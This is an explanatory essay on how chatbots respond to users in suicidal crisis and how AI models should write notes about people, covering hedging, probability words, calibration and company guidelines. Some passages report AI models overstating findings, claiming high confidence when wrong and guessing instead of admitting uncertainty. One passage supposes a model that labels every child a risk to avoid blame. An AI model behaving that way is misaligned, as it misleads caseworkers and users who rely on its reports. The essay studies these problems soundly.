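Forty-three volunteer therapists and trainees played five fictional clients. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, one per message in random order. The volunteers put each disclosure into their own words, then marked whether the reply named the risk, showed empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, gave a specific resource, and invited more discussion.

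Across 829 replies, the model nearly always expressed empathy and suggested some kind of support. It gave a specific resource 41 percent of the time but invited the client to keep talking only 14 percent of the time. When a client disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5 percent at the first message to 0.8 percent at the seventh. The model became more likely to name the risk over the same seven messages, so overlooked signs do not explain the decline.

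Every message added another risk factor, so the model may have stopped inviting replies because of the risk factors or simply because the conversation was getting longer. A comparison conversation of seven messages about moving house would have helped separate the two explanations. A reply without an invitation is milder than a refusal, since the client can still write back. Judd and colleagues warn that their rates may not apply to other models, and OLMo-2-32b is much weaker than the chatbots most people use now.

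Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 study by Santos and colleagues that applied the same five criteria to six other well-known models and found similar problems, with few keeping the conversation open. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources. Dana needs both the phone number and the invitation to talk.

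OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that produced 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. This is a large improvement by OpenAI's own standard, but it does not show whether users were safer.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, has begun to develop shared guidance. Saltz and Leibowicz argue in their primer for its March 2026 workshop that how a referral is made matters as much as the referral itself. A safety plan is a written list of warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to keep lethal means out of reach, so "Call 988" is not one. Clinicians also prefer a "warm handoff", in which they connect the patient directly to the next person. No chatbot can fully do this yet, but one could help Dana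 write a text to her sister and stay in the conversation until she has sent it.

The primer also compares chatbots to "gatekeepers", ordinary people who learn to ask about suicide, persuade someone to accept help and refer them to it. The comparison seems apt because it describes a useful role for the chatbot without implying that it is a therapist.

The guidance is unfinished. Partnership on AI's *When A Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist* promised three to five best practices on points where participants agree. The workshop also discussed whether chatbots should proactively continue conversations with users in crisis. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* adds the practical difficulty that some users would rather talk to the AI than to a human.

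There are good reasons not to keep people talking to a chatbot. Companies profit when users stay, and Common Sense Media, a child-safety organisation, warned in 2025 that a chatbot's empathetic tone can delay human help. Dana might spend an hour being comforted by a chatbot and tell nobody else during that time. The model's invitation to talk should therefore lead her towards another person, though she may not be ready to call one in the first five minutes.

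### Writing about somebody else

When a model writes a note about a person for someone else, the reader often can't ask that person what they meant. So the note has to separate what somebody observed, what the model infers from it, how confident the model is, and what else could explain the observation.

Suppose a model summarises Marcus's file for a new caseworker and writes, "Father has a history of threats to kill his daughter." This turns one message into a pattern and leaves out that he typed it to a chatbot. A better version, with invented details, would be:

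| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Observation | On 4 May Marcus typed to a chatbot that he would kill his daughter if she drew on the wall again. His earlier messages that day were about her not sleeping. A caseworker visited on 9 May and recorded no injuries. |
| Inference | He was exasperated and did not intend to hurt her. |
| Confidence | Fairly high, but based on one conversation and one visit. |
| Alternatives | He may be close to losing his temper with her. The file does not show whether anyone has asked how he copes at night. |

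The new version is much longer, which is a drawback for a caseworker with 30 cases. But it gives the caseworker a next step, which is to ask Marcus about the nights. The note does him little harm if he has never lost his temper. If he has, it is more useful than the original, which doesn't indicate when or why the danger might arise.

Wording can change how professionals treat someone. In *Do Words Matter?* (2018), Anna Goddu and colleagues gave 413 medical students and trainee doctors one of two notes about a fictional patient with sickle cell disease. Both notes contained the same medical facts, but one used stigmatising language. Those who read that note had a worse opinion of the patient and chose less aggressive treatment for his pain.

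Hedges also tend to disappear as people copy notes. A doctor writes, "Possible low mood; she says she is tired." The next person shortens this to "low mood", and a third person writes "history of depression". Each version looks like a reasonable summary of the one before. If each copy had an 80 percent chance of keeping the hedge, only about a third of notes would still have it after five copies.

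Copying on this scale is plausible. Jackson Steinkamp and colleagues (2022) found that half of the text in more than 100 million notes from one American health system duplicated earlier notes about the same patient. Software may lose hedges faster than people do. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared summaries by ten language models with the original papers. Most of the models turned limited findings into broader claims, and asking them to be accurate did not help. The study covered scientific papers, but a summary of case notes could drop a word like "possibly" just as easily.

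A sentence such as "Marcus typed that he would kill her" survives copying better than a guess hedged with "possibly." Its main verb shows where the claim came from, whereas a writer can delete "possibly" without changing anything else. Software could also store the confidence and date with each inference, copy them with it, and link to the original message. This would help with false entries created by note-taking tools, because the next caseworker could check whether the client had really mentioned suicide.

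### What readers understand by "possible" and "likely"

Even when a hedge is kept, it may mislead, because people disagree about how likely it makes something sound. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the report, had meant about a 65 percent chance. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

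Defining probability words helps only if readers see the definitions. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked more than 10,000 people in 24 countries to interpret sentences from climate reports, which give words such as "very likely" a fixed numerical meaning. Readers took the words to mean something closer to 50 percent than the scientists intended. Their interpretations were more accurate when the numbers appeared beside the words in the sentence.

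When the news is bad, a hedge can raise the reader's estimate of how likely it is to be true. In *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert asked people to imagine a doctor telling them that they would "possibly" develop a condition. They gave "possibly" a higher probability when the condition was deafness than when it was insomnia, partly because they thought the doctor was being tactful. A teacher who reads that a pupil is "possibly" being abused may likewise take the word as a gentle way of saying that the abuse is happening.

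US states generally require teachers to report a reasonable suspicion of abuse, so a teacher who reads "possible abuse" in a model's summary may have to act on it. The phrase could lead to a referral even if the model's estimate was 2 percent. "He arrived without lunch on three days this week" gives the teacher the evidence without the accusation. If the model has a well-founded estimate, "about 1 in 50" is clearer than "possible".

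### Does a model's stated confidence match its accuracy?

A numerical confidence estimate is useful only if it is calibrated, and models' estimates often have not been. The chatbots Weilnhammer and colleagues tested reported high confidence even in the emergencies they missed. Mahmud Omar and colleagues found a similar problem in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025), which tested 12 models on medical exam questions. The less accurate models tended to be more confident, and even the best ones reported almost as much confidence when wrong as when right.

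Models may have more information about their own uncertainty than they express. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, compared users' trust in an answer with the probability the model had assigned to it. Users overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident without making the answers better. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

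Training is part of the problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that tests usually give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who optimise for them produce models that guess. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues offered a partial solution by training models to state a confidence with each answer and penalising the gap between that confidence and whether the answer was right. This improved calibration considerably with no loss of accuracy.

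Training a model to state accurate probabilities is harder for guesses about people, because nobody may ever find out whether a particular person was suicidal. A model trained on psychologists' labels would only learn to state how likely psychologists are to agree with it. Newer models may well be better calibrated than those of 2025, but an agency should check this on its own cases. It could follow up 200 statements that a model had marked "likely" and count how many proved right. Until then, a model's probability in a case file should be labelled as untested.

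### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The two companies' published instructions partly address this. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. The model may raise points that could change the user's mind, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's decision as one they have made.

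According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec on context, such as memories and earlier conversations, requires the model to distinguish what a user has said from what the model has inferred. If something is unclear or sensitive, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. The same rule should apply to a guess that she is depressed, which would be worse to reveal because it might also be false.

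In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the response that would be best across all of them, which means considering base rates. Most people who ask for help with gift notes are harmless and happy, a few are like Dana, and a short question followed by help serves both groups fairly well. Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming bad intent on thin evidence, which would protect Marcus from a reply that treats him as a murderer.

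Anthropic tells Claude to treat users as adults by default and to adjust if there are signs that it is talking to a minor, but not to make unfounded assumptions about a user's age from indirect or inconclusive information. OpenAI relies more on a separate age-prediction system. In *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, OpenAI asks its models to take extra care with teenagers on subjects such as self-harm, without condescending to them or treating them as adults. The Spec's warning about private decisions is in some tension with a system that guesses a user's age from their habits, although an adult can appeal the guess.

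For users in distress, the first Model Spec, from 2024, cautioned against ending the conversation prematurely or pretending to know what they are feeling. That rules out both the hotline reply and the diagnosis. Anthropic lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, as long as there are no signs of risk. This sensibly limits nagging, but someone still has to decide whether Dana's message is a sign of risk.

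Neither company's instructions settle such borderline cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers, so they don't show what a model should do when the answer is difficult. A request like Dana's would make a better example. KIberblick also notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so a written rule may not describe what ChatGPT will do.

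### Can careful wording hide urgency?

A caseworker who reads "may", "some indications" and "other explanations are possible" could reasonably give the case low priority. In aviation, hinting at a danger instead of stating it has contributed to deaths. Before Air Florida Flight 90 took off from Washington in a snowstorm in 1982, the first officer remarked on the ice and then on the strange engine readings, but never told the captain to stop. The plane crashed into a bridge and 78 people died.

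Even a small probability can justify a mild response, so a model should express doubt about the facts but not about the action. It could write, "Please phone this family before five o'clock. There is perhaps a one in ten chance that the boy has no adult with him tonight." The request comes first and contains no hedge. Many hospitals also train staff to include a specific recommendation in their reports, though they begin with the immediate problem and put the recommendation last.

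Tentative wording is appropriate only when the evidence is ambiguous. If Dana writes that she has just swallowed a bottle of pills, the chatbot should tell her to call emergency services now. Suggesting an innocent explanation for her message would delay help she may urgently need.

Writers may hedge to protect themselves. A model trained to avoid blame could label every child in a class a "possible risk" so that it could never be faulted for missing one. Readers would soon ignore the phrase, even in the few cases where it mattered. Requiring a specific observation and a specific request with each guess makes this harder, because the model can't flag a child without them.

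### Is any such remark intrusive?

Some people will object that Dana asked for help with notes, not for an opinion about her state of mind. If 3 percent of the people who send the same message as Dana are suicidal, the other 97 percent will get a question they didn't need. A good friend might ask the same question, but she chose her friends, and she may not want software to look for signs of illness in what she types.

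The objection is much stronger against some remarks than others. The question about suicide rests on words that Dana chose and can see, and what help she needs depends on her answer. If a chatbot tells a user that her sentences have become simpler and asks about dementia, it is using something she never meant to reveal, and it may have nothing useful to offer. Guesses from old conversations are also more intrusive than guesses from the current one. A question that is harmless once becomes insulting when repeated, for example if a novelist whose heroine plans her own death has to reassure the chatbot at every chapter.

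These are good reasons to ask rarely, explain what prompted the question and accept the answer, but not to avoid asking altogether, because silence also harms the three people who are suicidal. If Dana says she is moving abroad, the software should not store a note that she may be suicidal, since that would keep the chatbot's guess and discard her correction.

Whether the question is intrusive also depends on who learns the answer. If a "yes" could lead to an alert to a relative or the police, the chatbot should tell Dana before she replies. The warning may discourage an honest answer, but if she first finds out when her mother rings, she is unlikely to answer honestly again.
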